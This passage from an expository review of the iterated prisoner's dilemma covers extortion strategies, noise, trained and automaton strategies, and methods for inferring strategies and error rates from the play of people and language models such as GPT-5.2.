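*Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) examines how zero-determinant strategies perform under noise. The balancing argument above still works for execution noise if we apply it to Ann's realised moves, but she can no longer achieve some of the probabilities she needs. At ε = 0.05, for example, she can't cooperate less than 5% of the time after mutual defection.

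With χ = 3 and this much noise, Ann can still gain three times as much as Ben, but only if both gains are measured from a baseline of at least 1.325 points instead of 1. If Ben always intends to cooperate, noise lowers her average from 3.73 to 3.52 and raises his from 1.91 to 2.06. When scores fall below the baseline, she loses three times as much as he does. If Ben plays ALLD, for example, he averages 1.26 points and she averages 1.12. Noise at this level therefore weakens Ann's extortion, but Ben still earns more by cooperating than by always defecting.

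Extortioners face a larger problem when they meet each other. If each player must gain three times as much above 1 as the other, both must get exactly 1. An unconditional cooperator in a population of extortioners earns 1.91, nearly double what the extortioners earn against each other, so cooperation can spread.

*The evolution of extortion in iterated prisoner's dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found that, in evolutionary models with reasonably large populations, extortion helped cooperation get started but did not last. Extortion persisted in very small populations. It also did well when two separate populations adapted to each other, where it benefited the population that evolved more slowly, because the slower side can hold out while the other makes concessions.

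Stewart and Plotkin reached a similar conclusion about large populations in *From extortion to generosity* (2013). They found that the successful strategies were generous, meaning that they accept the larger share of any loss when cooperation falls short. This also held against opponents with longer memories. GTFT is generous in this sense in the game with costs and benefits.

Extortion becomes more useful if a player can tell whom it is facing. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in populations but can be effective if players recognise their opponents and treat their own kind differently. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies in simulated populations. The ones that best resisted invasion used a handshake,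 an opening sequence of moves by which copies identify each other. They cooperated only after a successful handshake, so recognition produced cooperation only within their own group.

An extortioner in a single long relationship doesn't have these problems. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people played many rounds against either an extortionate or a generous computer program. The extortionate program earned more, and people cooperated about equally with both.

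### Adaptive players that meet their copies

A player who models its partner can exploit unconditional cooperators and give up quickly on constant defectors. Hutter's CooperateISO strategy combines this ability with Longterm TFT. It starts by playing Longterm TFT while estimating how often the partner cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If the best reply to this estimated behavior would earn a significantly higher payoff, it switches to that reply. In 400-round matches against 239 published strategies, CooperateISO outscored every earlier strategy at noise levels of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

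Two copies of it do badly together. While both play Longterm TFT, each sees that the other forgives and calculates that defecting will go unpunished. Both start defecting, update their estimates, and find that defection is now the best reply to a defector. Each calculation is reasonable given what the player has seen, but neither player allows for the other making the same one.

Hutter fixed this by adding a rule that returns the player to Longterm TFT if the switch has significantly lowered its payoff. When two copies play each other, payoffs still drop for a few dozen rounds and then recover. To guard against extortion, he added a second rule that returns the player to Longterm TFT if its partner is averaging significantly more than 3 points.

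The second rule gives up some payoff by design. A player who always finds the best reply to a memory-one strategy will also give in to an extortioner, so a partner who understands this has a reason to extort. No strategy can both adapt perfectly to every memory-one partner and ensure that its partner's best policy is to cooperate fully. Protecting against extortion gave up little in the tournament, where the strategy with both rules still beat the best earlier ones at all four noise levels.

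### Finite automata

Limited computation can also support cooperation in games that end after a known number of rounds. Backward induction leads to defection throughout such games, but a player has to count the rounds to defect at the right moment. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a limit on the number of states can prevent a player from counting that far.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds without noise, Ann plays GRIM, and Ben's automaton has at most 99 states. As long as Ben cooperates, Ann does too, so his automaton receives the same input every round. It must return to an earlier state by round 100, and from there it repeats its earlier moves, so if it hasn't defected by round 99, it never will. Defecting in round 99 earns Ben 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, and defecting earlier earns him less than continued cooperation. He therefore gains nothing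 by deviating from GRIM. With 100 states, he could cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round.

Neyman also found that considerably larger machines can reach nearly cooperative equilibria with more complicated strategies if the game is long enough. In the simple example, however, one extra state destroys cooperation. More capability leads to less cooperation there, but this result depends on the players knowing which round is last and on every move being carried out as intended.

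In 1993, Elchanan Ben-Porath studied what a larger automaton can gain over a smaller one. Suppose one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they don't. A small automaton's choices eventually form a repeating pattern, so a large enough opponent can identify the pattern and win. But the larger automaton gains a lasting advantage only if its size grows exponentially with the smaller one's, because the number of patterns it must tell apart grows so quickly.

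A smaller automaton has a better defence in the prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't need to be unpredictable. ALLD needs only one state and, without noise, guarantees at least 1 point a round against any opponent. A much larger automaton can therefore exploit a small one only if the small one sometimes cooperates.

### Trained strategies in a noisy tournament

These results show what is possible, but not what training to maximise payoff tends to produce. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of strategy to score well against a collection of more than 170 opponents. One kind looked up its next move in a table, using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Others were finite automata, automata with random transitions (hidden Markov models), and small neural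 networks that received recent moves and running totals of each side's cooperation and defection. Most training runs lasted 500 generations, keeping and varying the best 10 of 40 candidates in each.

They then ran a tournament with 176 entrants and 200 rounds per match. In the noisy version, each move had a 5% chance of flipping. They repeated both versions 50,000 times, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the six highest scorers in the noisy version. A player wins a match by scoring more than its partner. With these payoffs, that happens exactly when it has defected more often than its partner.

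| Rank with noise | Strategy | Points per round with noise | Matches won with noise | Rank without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DBS, designed by Au and Nau | 2.573 | 59% | 12 |
| 2 | Neural network trained with noise | 2.534 | 43% | 11 |
| 3 | 16-state automaton trained with noise | 2.515 | 51% | 5 |
| 4 | Neural network trained without noise | 2.410 | 79% | 7 |
| 5 | 4-state automaton trained without noise | 2.393 | 42% | 8 |
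| 6 | Hidden Markov model trained without noise | 2.392 | 50% | 2 |

DBS looks for consistent rules in its partner's behaviour and treats isolated exceptions as possible accidents. It then searches five moves ahead for its best reply. It took first place in at least three quarters of the repetitions, but needed six times as much computing time as the third-placed automaton.

The lookup table that won without noise dropped out of the top 15 when noise was added. Harper and colleagues suggest that remembering the last two rounds is not enough in a noisy game, where accidents are mixed with retaliation and attempts to make peace. The neural networks' running totals contain the kind of information that Longterm TFT uses. This may partly explain why the networks did better, but no experiment tested this by removing the totals.

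Training with noise didn't guarantee success, since a third strategy trained that way came only eleventh. The ranking also isn't a general measure of skill, because the trained strategies had practised against many of the opponents they later met, and their success depended partly on that familiarity. DBS's lead may also depend on the noise level. Harper and colleagues report that it didn't win at 1% noise, whereas Hutter, with a larger collection of opponents, found it the best of the earlier strategies at every noise level he tested from 1% to 10%. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, examined 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

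Harper and colleagues describe their trained strategies as generally cooperative, not defecting first and quickly punishing defectors. But the cooperation rates behind this description, including those for the noisy tournament's top three, come from matches without noise, so it is hard to tell whether the winners cooperated or exploited their opponents when there was noise. Training for total payoff did not produce extortioners, perhaps because several practice opponents retaliated harshly. One extortionate entrant in the noiseless tournament outscored about 86% of its partners but didn't reach the top 15 in total points.

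The best available evidence of exploitation in the noisy matches is the share of matches each strategy won, meaning those in which it defected more often than its partner. The top three won roughly half of their matches, so they don't look like systematic exploiters. But the fourth-placed network won 79% of its matches, with a score only slightly above the fifth-placed automaton's 2.393. Wins alone don't show how many of the network's extra defections were retaliation and how many were deliberate cheating.

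## Measuring strategies and error rates from observed play

The organisers of a computer tournament can read each strategy's code. People and language models have no such code, so researchers have to infer a rule that could have produced their moves. Few players fit a simple rule perfectly, and researchers usually count the moves that don't fit as errors, so the error rate depends on which rules they tried.

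### Conditional cooperation rates

The simplest method sorts a player's moves by the outcome of the previous round. If Ann cooperated in 45 of the 50 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, her rate after CC is 90%. Doing the same for CD, DC and DD gives four rates to compare with those of the named strategies. Without noise, TFT's rates are 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reduces the four rates to three contrasts. Reciprocity is how much more a player cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is the same difference for the player's own last move. Matching is how much more a player cooperates after both made the same move than after their moves differed. TFT scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other two, while WSLS scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others.

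As a shortcut, some researchers subtract the cooperation rate after DC from the rate after CD. The result equals persistence minus reciprocity, so high persistence can hide reciprocity. A player with a persistence of 0.5 and a reciprocity of 0.2 scores +0.3, while TFT scores −1, so the player looks like the opposite of a reciprocator even though it does respond to its partner.

Averaging over players causes a different problem, because it can make a group look persistent even when no player's choice depends on the last round. Suppose half of a group plays ALLC and half plays ALLD, without noise. Everyone who cooperated in the last round cooperates again, and everyone who defected defects again. The group's combined cooperation rates are therefore 100% after CC and CD and 0% after DC and DD, the same as for perfect persistence. *Payoff scaling* found more persistence than reciprocity in all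 five models it compared. But it combined games in which the prompt described the model as cooperative with games in which the prompt described it as selfish, so some of the persistence may come from this kind of mixing.

The most informative outcomes can also be rare. Two players who almost always intend to cooperate at ε = 0.05 reach CD in about 5% of rounds. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 observations, so we might need 2,000 rounds to learn how Ann responds to a lone defection by Ben.

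### The strategy frequency estimation method

The strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM) starts from complete strategies instead of separate rates. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) credits it to Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) and to Fudenberg and colleagues.

The researcher first chooses a set of candidate strategies, such as ALLD, TFT and GRIM. For each round of the game, the researcher then works out which move each candidate would make, given the moves both players had actually made so far.

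The method then assumes that a player who follows a strategy makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and the opposite move with probability γ. This γ is the tremble rate. If a strategy prescribes m of a player's n moves correctly, the probability that it would produce exactly those moves is

L = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(n − m).

This probability is the strategy's likelihood. The researcher doesn't know which strategy each player uses, so the method averages the likelihoods, weighting each strategy k by its unknown share of the population, π_k. For player i this gives

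π₁L_i1 + π₂L_i2 + … + π_K L_iK,

where the shares add up to 1. A computer multiplies these averages together across all the players and searches for the shares and the value of γ that make the product as large as possible. (In practice it adds logarithms, because the product is extremely small.)

At the best-fitting values, each strategy's share equals the probability that a player is using it, averaged across players. SFEM can therefore estimate the shares without assigning any player to a single strategy. A player whose moves fit TFT and GRIM equally well adds to the estimated shares of both.

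### One unexplained defection

Suppose Ann and Ben play ten rounds. Both cooperate until Ann defects in round 4. Ben defects in round 5, and both cooperate from round 6 on. The table shows their moves and the moves Ann would have made under each of two strategies.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
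| Ben's move | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT for Ann | C | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| GRIM for Ann | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |

TFT mispredicts two of Ann's moves, her defection in round 4 and her cooperation in round 6, when TFT would have retaliated. With γ = 0.05, its likelihood is 0.95⁸ × 0.05² = 0.0017. GRIM correctly predicts only her first three moves. Under GRIM, Ann's own defection triggers permanent defection, so her six cooperative moves after it all count as errors.

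GTFT prescribes the same moves as TFT except in round 6, where it forgives with probability g. With g = 1/3, Ann could have cooperated in that round because she forgave and made no error, or because she meant to retaliate and made one. The probability that she cooperates is therefore (1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.05) = 0.35, compared with 0.05 under TFT, so her moves are seven times as likely under GTFT.

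| Strategy | Likelihood at γ = 0.05 | Best-fitting γ if it is the only candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 0.0000000007 | 70% |
| TFT | 0.0017 | 20% |
| GTFT (g = 1/3) | 0.0116 | 12% |
| ALLC | 0.0315 | 10% |

If TFT, GTFT and GRIM are the only candidates and are equally common, the probability that Ann plays GTFT is 87.5%. If we add ALLC as a fourth equally common candidate, that probability falls to 26% and ALLC becomes the most likely strategy at 70%. Contrite TFT would fit Ann's moves exactly as well as ALLC, because a contrite player who defects by mistake in round 4 accepts Ben's retaliation and keeps cooperating.

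The estimated error rate depends on which candidate strategy we assume Ann was playing. In the last column of the table, the same ten moves give a rate of 20% for TFT, 12% for GTFT and 10% for ALLC.

The timing of the unexplained move also matters, because these strategies prescribe different moves only after a defection. If Ann had defected in round 10 instead, with no other defections, all four strategies would have had a likelihood of 0.0315.

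### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos used SFEM in a laboratory experiment with 234 people. Each person played seven games with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. In three treatments the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of earlier ones. People could not chat with it in the first of these, chatted once before each game in the second, and chatted before every round in the third. In the fourth treatment, people played one another and chatted before every round.

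The computer carried out every move as chosen, so ε was zero. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat per game and 85% with a chat before every round.

The candidate strategies were ALLD, ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2, which punishes a defection for two rounds. Anwar and Georgalos followed the design of an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, which had used 24 candidates, but they kept to six because a long list can overfit such short games. The table gives their estimates for the human players.

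| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat per game | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| ALLC | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| TFT | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| GRIM | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| WSLS | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| T2 | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Tremble rate (γ) | 16.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

ALLD almost disappeared once people could chat. When they chatted before every round, TFT was the most common strategy against a person and ALLC the most common against GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocated with other people but cooperated unconditionally with the AI.

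The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The difference in the ALLC share is 25.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 52. Five of the six candidate strategies also prescribe the same moves until somebody defects. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection in the same game, so most of the data could not distinguish ALLC from TFT or GRIM. Anwar and Georgalos advise reading the shares as play that is consistent with a strategy.

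Their estimates for GPT-5.2 show the same weakness. The model's GRIM share was 43% with one chat per game and zero with a chat before every round, yet it cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games in every treatment. They attribute the difference to the histories its human partners produced and don't claim that GPT-5.2 changed its strategy.

### What the tremble rates in that experiment mean

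GPT-5.2's tremble rate was between 2.4% and 3.4%, far below the human rates of 9% to 16.5%. A low tremble rate means only that the six candidate strategies describe a player's moves well, so the difference does not show that the model is a more reliable player.

Each person made 30 moves over the seven games, so a rate of 16.5% means that about five didn't fit the person's estimated strategy. Some may have been slips. But the method assumed that each person used a single strategy in all seven games, so it would count a change of strategy between games as errors. People who couldn't chat probably did change, since both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in their first three games and 52% in their last three. GPT-5.2 could not learn from one game to the next, so it had no such reason to change.

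SFEM also gives every player in a treatment the same γ. That is a poor assumption for testing whether some players err less than others, for example when comparing people of different cognitive ability. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) estimated a similar model with a separate tremble rate for each person.

SFEM also treats errors that lose a little payoff and errors that lose a lot as equally likely. For this reason, *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses a model in which people are more likely to choose an option the more it is worth compared with the alternative, and a separate tremble rate covers slips and inattention. In this model, people choose inconsistently between two options of nearly equal value even without slipping.

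### Classifiers trained on noisy play

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applied SFEM to language models, scoring a model's play from 0 to 1 for each strategy. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so they measure how closely the play resembles each strategy rather than population shares.

Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that learns to label examples, to identify a player's strategy from its moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained several kinds of classifier on artificial games played by ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS players, with execution noise of either zero or 5%. The best was an LSTM, a neural network that reads the moves in order, which was right about 94% of the time with 5% noise.

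They then gave it ten-round games played by language models and kept only the games where it assigned a probability above 0.9 to a single strategy for each player. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B played WSLS 46.5% of the time, the largest share of any strategy for any of the four models they examined. But they describe the model in their conclusion as often defaulting to ALLD, which doesn't match that result.

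The 94% accuracy applies only to players who use one of the four strategies. The classifier has no "none of these" label, so any label it gives a GTFT or GRIM player is wrong. The 0.9 threshold removes some of these cases, but a classifier can label a player with high confidence even when its training data included no players of that kind.

*Payoff scaling*, by some of the same researchers, tested a similar classifier at higher noise levels. Its accuracy was 98.5% on noise levels it had trained on, 93.6% at 10% noise and 81.1% at 20%. The artificial players in these tests faced random opponents, so every outcome was common. A language model that plays a copy of itself may meet no defections, and then ALLC, TFT and WSLS produce identical moves. The classifier is therefore probably less accurate in real games that are mostly cooperative.

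*Payoff scaling* first checks whether any of the four strategies matches all ten of a player's moves. If exactly one does, the player gets that label. If several do, a classifier chooses among them, and if none does, it chooses from all four. About 95% of the TFT labels and 97% of the WSLS labels came from games that no strategy fitted.

Even a perfect match proves little if the true strategy is not on the list. Suppose Ann plays GRIM without any errors, and Ben defects once, in round 4, then cooperates for the rest of the game. Ann cooperates for four rounds and defects for the remaining six. WSLS would do the same, because after switching to defection it would earn 5 points every round and so would keep defecting. None of the other three strategies fits, so the method would label Ann a WSLS player.

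### Distance to the nearest strategy

*Payoff scaling* also calculates an error rate without the classifier. It counts how many of a player's ten moves depart from each of the four strategies, takes the smallest count, averages it over all of a model's games and divides by ten. The rate was lowest for Grok 4.20 (0.073) and Qwen3 235B (0.074), and highest for GPT-5.4 Nano (0.212) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.207). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 0.108. These games also had no noise.

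A player who chooses every move by coin toss is a useful benchmark. Against another such player, it is on average about 3.3 moves away from the nearest of the four strategies. This implies an error rate of 0.33 rather than 0.5, because picking the best-fitting strategy after seeing the moves always makes the fit look better than it is. The error rates of GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 are therefore nearly two thirds of the benchmark's.

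For players who use some other strategy, the method errs in the opposite direction and counts sensible moves as mistakes. The models knew the game would last ten rounds. If a model plays TFT with a cooperative partner but defects in the last round, it gets an implied error rate of 0.1 for a move that raises its payoff. A model that reasoned about the end of the game would therefore look less reliable than one that didn't.

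A model can also get a low error rate without any skill, because one that always makes the same move matches ALLC or ALLD perfectly even if it ignores its partner. Qwen3 and Grok made the same move in all ten rounds in about 60% of their games, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model with a low error rate may still have misunderstood the game. Qwen3 cooperated about 7% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative and 80% when the prompt called it selfish. *Payoff scaling* suggests that the prompt's story about a criminal interrogation left it unclear whether cooperating meant helping the partner or the authorities. A model that consistently reverses the two makes no errors by this measure.

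### Why an inferred error rate is not execution noise

An experimenter sets execution noise in advance, whereas an inferred error rate is the share of moves that didn't fit the candidate strategies. The two could easily be confused. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, each move became a signal that was correct 90% of the time, and payoffs depended on the signal, much as with execution noise of 0.1. Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs without noise, and SFEM still gave tremble rates of 9% to 16.5%.

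Mistaking a strategy missing from the list for execution error can change a prediction considerably. *Payoff scaling* uses the error rates it infers to set the noise level in a simulated population of players who copy successful strategies. With the original payoffs, ALLD's long-run share is 61% at ε = 0.05 and 94% at ε = 0.2. If a model's inferred rate of 0.2 came mostly from a missing strategy, the 94% figure would be weak evidence of how such models would fare. The researchers warn that a fixed chance of flipping a move is a coarse description of why language models depart from rules.

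In some cases, no amount of data could show whether an unexplained move was deliberate or an error. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* represents a fixed rule with execution noise as a strategy that randomises. If Ann deliberately cooperated with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 after CC, CD, DC and DD, and her moves never flipped, she would play exactly like a WSLS player with ε = 0.1.

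The pattern of a player's departures from TFT often helps distinguish slips from deliberate generosity. Slips should be about equally common after every outcome, whereas GTFT departs from TFT only after the partner has defected. If Ann's departures almost always consist of cooperating after Ben defects, generosity explains them better than carelessness does. But she might also have overlooked his defections, which would produce the same pattern.

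### Designs that separate the explanations

To go further, researchers need information that the moves don't contain. The table lists a check for each possible source of an unexplained move.

| Possible source | Check |
|---|---|
| Noise set by the experimenter | Record each chosen move before the computer can flip it |
| The player's own slip | Tell the player to follow a fixed rule and count the departures |
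| Deliberate randomness | Show the player the same history many times |
| A misread history | Ask the player what happened in particular rounds |
| A missing strategy | Add candidates and test them on games left out of the estimation |

Recording the chosen move is the simplest of these checks. The computer receives each player's choice before any flip, so it can easily store both the chosen move and the move made. The researcher can then apply SFEM to the chosen moves, using the moves made as the history that players responded to, so that the tremble rate excludes the experimenter's noise.

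If only the visible moves survive, the researcher can still subtract the average effect of the noise. The correction is the same one that recovers intended from realised cooperation. If γ is the tremble rate estimated from visible moves, the player's own error rate is

e = (γ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This is an average, so it can't show which defections were accidents. It also doesn't solve the problem of missing strategies, because e includes every choice that the candidate strategies fail to explain.

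Showing a player the same history repeatedly works better for language models than for people, because a model can start each trial with no memory of the earlier ones. If a model forgives a certain defection in a third of 300 trials, its response at that point in the game is random. If it forgives every time, the unexplained move follows a rule that the researcher hasn't yet identified. The software also adds some randomness when it picks a model's words, which the researcher can adjust. Repeating the test with less of this randomness would show how much of the variation comes from the software.

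Players can also say what rule they are following. Anwar and Georgalos coded the chat messages in their experiment and compared them with later moves. When a player announced TFT in a chat before a game, 95.8% of that player's moves in the game were consistent with it, compared with 91.6% for GRIM. The remaining 4.2% and 8.4% of moves departed from the player's own stated rule, so these rates don't depend on the researcher's list of candidate strategies.

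However, these figures combine people with GPT-5.2, and only about a fifth of the human messages before a game stated a rule. Some of the stated rules were bluffs. When chat was available before every round, players who had threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where their partner then defected. A failure to punish could be a slip, a change of mind or a bluff.

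## Evidence from people: cognitive ability, mistakes and cooperation

In experiments with people, researchers can test ability before anyone plays, so they don't have to infer it from the moves. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, did this with students at the University of Warwick. The final version of their study appeared in 2019.

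### Groups sorted by an intelligence test

The students first took a Raven test, a reasoning test in which they choose the image that completes a pattern. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers didn't tell them how they had formed the groups. Of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that the groups were based on intelligence.

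Each session lasted 45 minutes, and the students met a new partner in every game. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, and δ was 0.75, so a game lasted four rounds on average. The computer carried out every move as chosen.

These payoffs make cooperation easy to sustain. Defecting against a cooperator gains only 2 points, while mutual defection earns each player 23 points less than mutual cooperation in every later round. GRIM has a higher expected payoff than ALLD as long as a player thinks there is at least a 16% chance that the partner is playing GRIM.

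The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring group. Faster players fit more games into 45 minutes, but extra practice doesn't explain the gap. Even after the same number of games, the strategy of always defecting (ALLD) accounted for an estimated 21% of play in the high-scoring group and 43% in the low-scoring group.

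The high scorers were not simply more inclined to cooperate. When Proto and colleagues lowered δ to 0.5, both groups cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium at that δ, but attempting it was riskier because the threshold rose from 16% to 38%.

They also sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism and is closer to a disposition than to a capability. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more at the start, but most of the difference disappeared as the students gained experience. Intelligence, by contrast, had no effect at first but a large one later.

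### When a short-run gain conflicts with a long-run loss

The Warwick students played four games, which helped to show where intelligence mattered. In two of them, a player can gain immediately by breaking an arrangement that benefits both players. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, both players can compromise and earn 48 each, but either can take 52 and leave the partner with 12. The high-scoring groups did better in both games.

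The other two games have no such temptation. In the stag hunt, each player earns 48 if both choose the joint project, and a player who abandons it gets 25. In the battle of the sexes, players do well by taking turns at the better outcome, and a player who breaks the pattern gets nothing. High scorers found the turn-taking pattern somewhat faster, but once a pair had settled on a good arrangement in either game, high and low scorers kept to it equally well.

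Proto and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in carrying out a strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, they counted a defection immediately after mutual cooperation as an error, because none of the strategies they had identified called for it. Low scorers made this error more often. The researchers compare it to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule when asked but fail to apply it.

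Such a defection is very likely a mistake, in that it loses points. It gains 2 points, but if the partner retaliates once, as TFT would, the player loses 36 points in the next round. At δ = 0.75, a single defection raises the player's expected score only if fewer than about 7% of partners would retaliate. But a player could make this mistake by miscalculating or giving in to temptation, as well as by losing track of a plan, and the moves look the same in each case.

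In the last five games, conditional strategies such as TFT would have earned about 28% more than ALLD in the low-scoring groups, yet ALLD still made up 44% of play there. This suggests that the low scorers were not just responding sensibly to uncooperative partners.

### Mixing abler and less able players

In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) tested what happens when people of different ability play each other. The experiment involved 214 people in Heidelberg and used the same payoffs and the same δ. About half played in sessions separated by Raven score, as at Warwick. The rest played in mixed sessions with equal numbers from above and below the median. Each person played up to 42 games, again without execution noise.

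The separated sessions repeated the Warwick pattern. The table compares them with the mixed sessions.

| Difference from the mixed sessions | Cooperation, first 20 games | Points per round, first 20 games | Cooperation, later games | Points per round, later games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring sessions | +10 points | +2.5 | +7 points | +1.7 |
| Low-scoring sessions | −22 points | −5.6 | −22 points | −5.7 |

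The high-scoring sessions' lead in the later games was not statistically significant, while the low-scoring sessions stayed well behind. Mixing therefore helped the less able players and hurt the more able players, at least early on. Since the separated groups were equal in size, these figures imply that mixing raised average earnings by about 1.5 points a round in the first 20 games and 2 points afterwards.

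Players within a session influence one another, so the 16 sessions provide less evidence than 214 independent players would. But the separated groups diverged in the same way in two countries, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### Estimating the errors

Proto and colleagues estimated how often people failed to carry out their strategies by treating each strategy as an automaton and allowing two kinds of error. In an action error, a player is in the right state but makes the wrong move. In a transition error, the player moves to the wrong state, for example by forgetting that the partner has just defected. The researchers link transition errors to working memory and action errors to inattention.

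Suppose Ann plays GRIM and is punishing Ben. If she cooperates once through an action error, she goes back to defecting in the next round. If a transition error returns her to the cooperative state, she keeps cooperating until somebody defects again. For a TFT player, the two errors look the same after the first round because TFT's next state depends only on the partner's move. ALLC and ALLD each have one state, so they allow only action errors. The estimated split between the two kinds of error is therefore less reliable than their estimated total.

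The researchers divided each person's play into blocks of five games and found which of ALLD, ALLC, TFT and GRIM best fitted each block. The table shows the average error rates and how often ALLC or ALLD was the best fit. When strategies tie, each one is counted, so a player who always cooperated with cooperative partners would count towards ALLC, TFT and GRIM.

| Players | Action errors | Transition errors | ALLC fits best | ALLD fits best |
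|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler, separated | 2.8% | 1.5% | 66% | 6% |
| Abler, mixed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 56% | 8% |
| Less able, mixed | 4.2% | 2.0% | 52% | 13% |
| Less able, separated | 7.1% | 2.7% | 23% | 29% |

Across all players, an IQ ten points higher was associated with an action error rate about 1.1 percentage points lower and a transition error rate 0.5 points lower. The result for action errors was only marginally significant.

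These error rates also fell with practice, so they are not fixed traits of a person. Among less able players in separated sessions, action errors dropped from 9.0% in the first half to 3.8% in the second.

The less able players made fewer action errors in mixed-ability groups than among themselves. Proto and colleagues suggest that harsher partners may have made them concentrate. The estimation method may also explain some of the drop, because players cooperated more in mixed groups, and steady cooperation is consistent with several of the candidate strategies.

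### Did abler players exploit weaker ones?

More able players became harsher in mixed sessions, but mainly in response to defection. After they cooperated and their partner defected, they were significantly less likely to cooperate than more able players in separated sessions were. Less able players showed no such change. ALLD (always defect) was the best fit for only 2% of more able players' blocks in the second half of the mixed sessions, which suggests that they were not mostly exploiting their partners.

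The combined sessions at Warwick also suggest that high scorers did not owe their higher earnings to exploiting low scorers. High scorers cooperated more often than low scorers, whereas exploiters would have defected more often than their partners. The two groups' earnings converged by the end.

However, these games gave more able players little reason to exploit their partners. Against a partner who always cooperates, a defector earns 50 points instead of 48, and the partner earns 36 fewer. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the defector would earn two thirds more than a cooperator. The results suggest that more able people don't exploit less able ones for a 4% gain, but provide little evidence of what such people would do for a large one.

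The players also didn't know how able their partners were. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues disclosed players' intelligence in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted lower-ability partners less. This looks more like caution than exploitation, but it suggests that the benefits of mixing may depend on players not knowing who is more able.

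### Leniency and forgiveness when moves go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues studied noise instead of ability. They recruited 384 people at Harvard. As in the earlier equilibrium calculations, δ was 7/8 and b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, with a cost of 2 units. At each ratio, the computer flipped each move with probability 1/8. At the highest ratio, other groups played with an error rate of 1/16 or zero. All players knew the error rate.

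Their title, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, refers to two separate qualities. A lenient player doesn't retaliate for a first defection. A forgiving player may retaliate, but later returns to cooperation. TFT is forgiving without being lenient, and tit-for-two-tats is both. A version of GRIM that waits for two or three rounds with defections before giving up for ever is lenient without being forgiving. (GTFT's chance g of forgiving a defection is partly leniency in this sense.)

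The researchers measured leniency as the share of players who cooperated again after a partner's first defection, when both had cooperated until then. They measured forgiveness as the share who went back to cooperating after starting to punish. The table covers the last four games of each session.

| b/c | Noise (ε) | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
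| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The researchers report two different leniency figures for the lowest ratio.)

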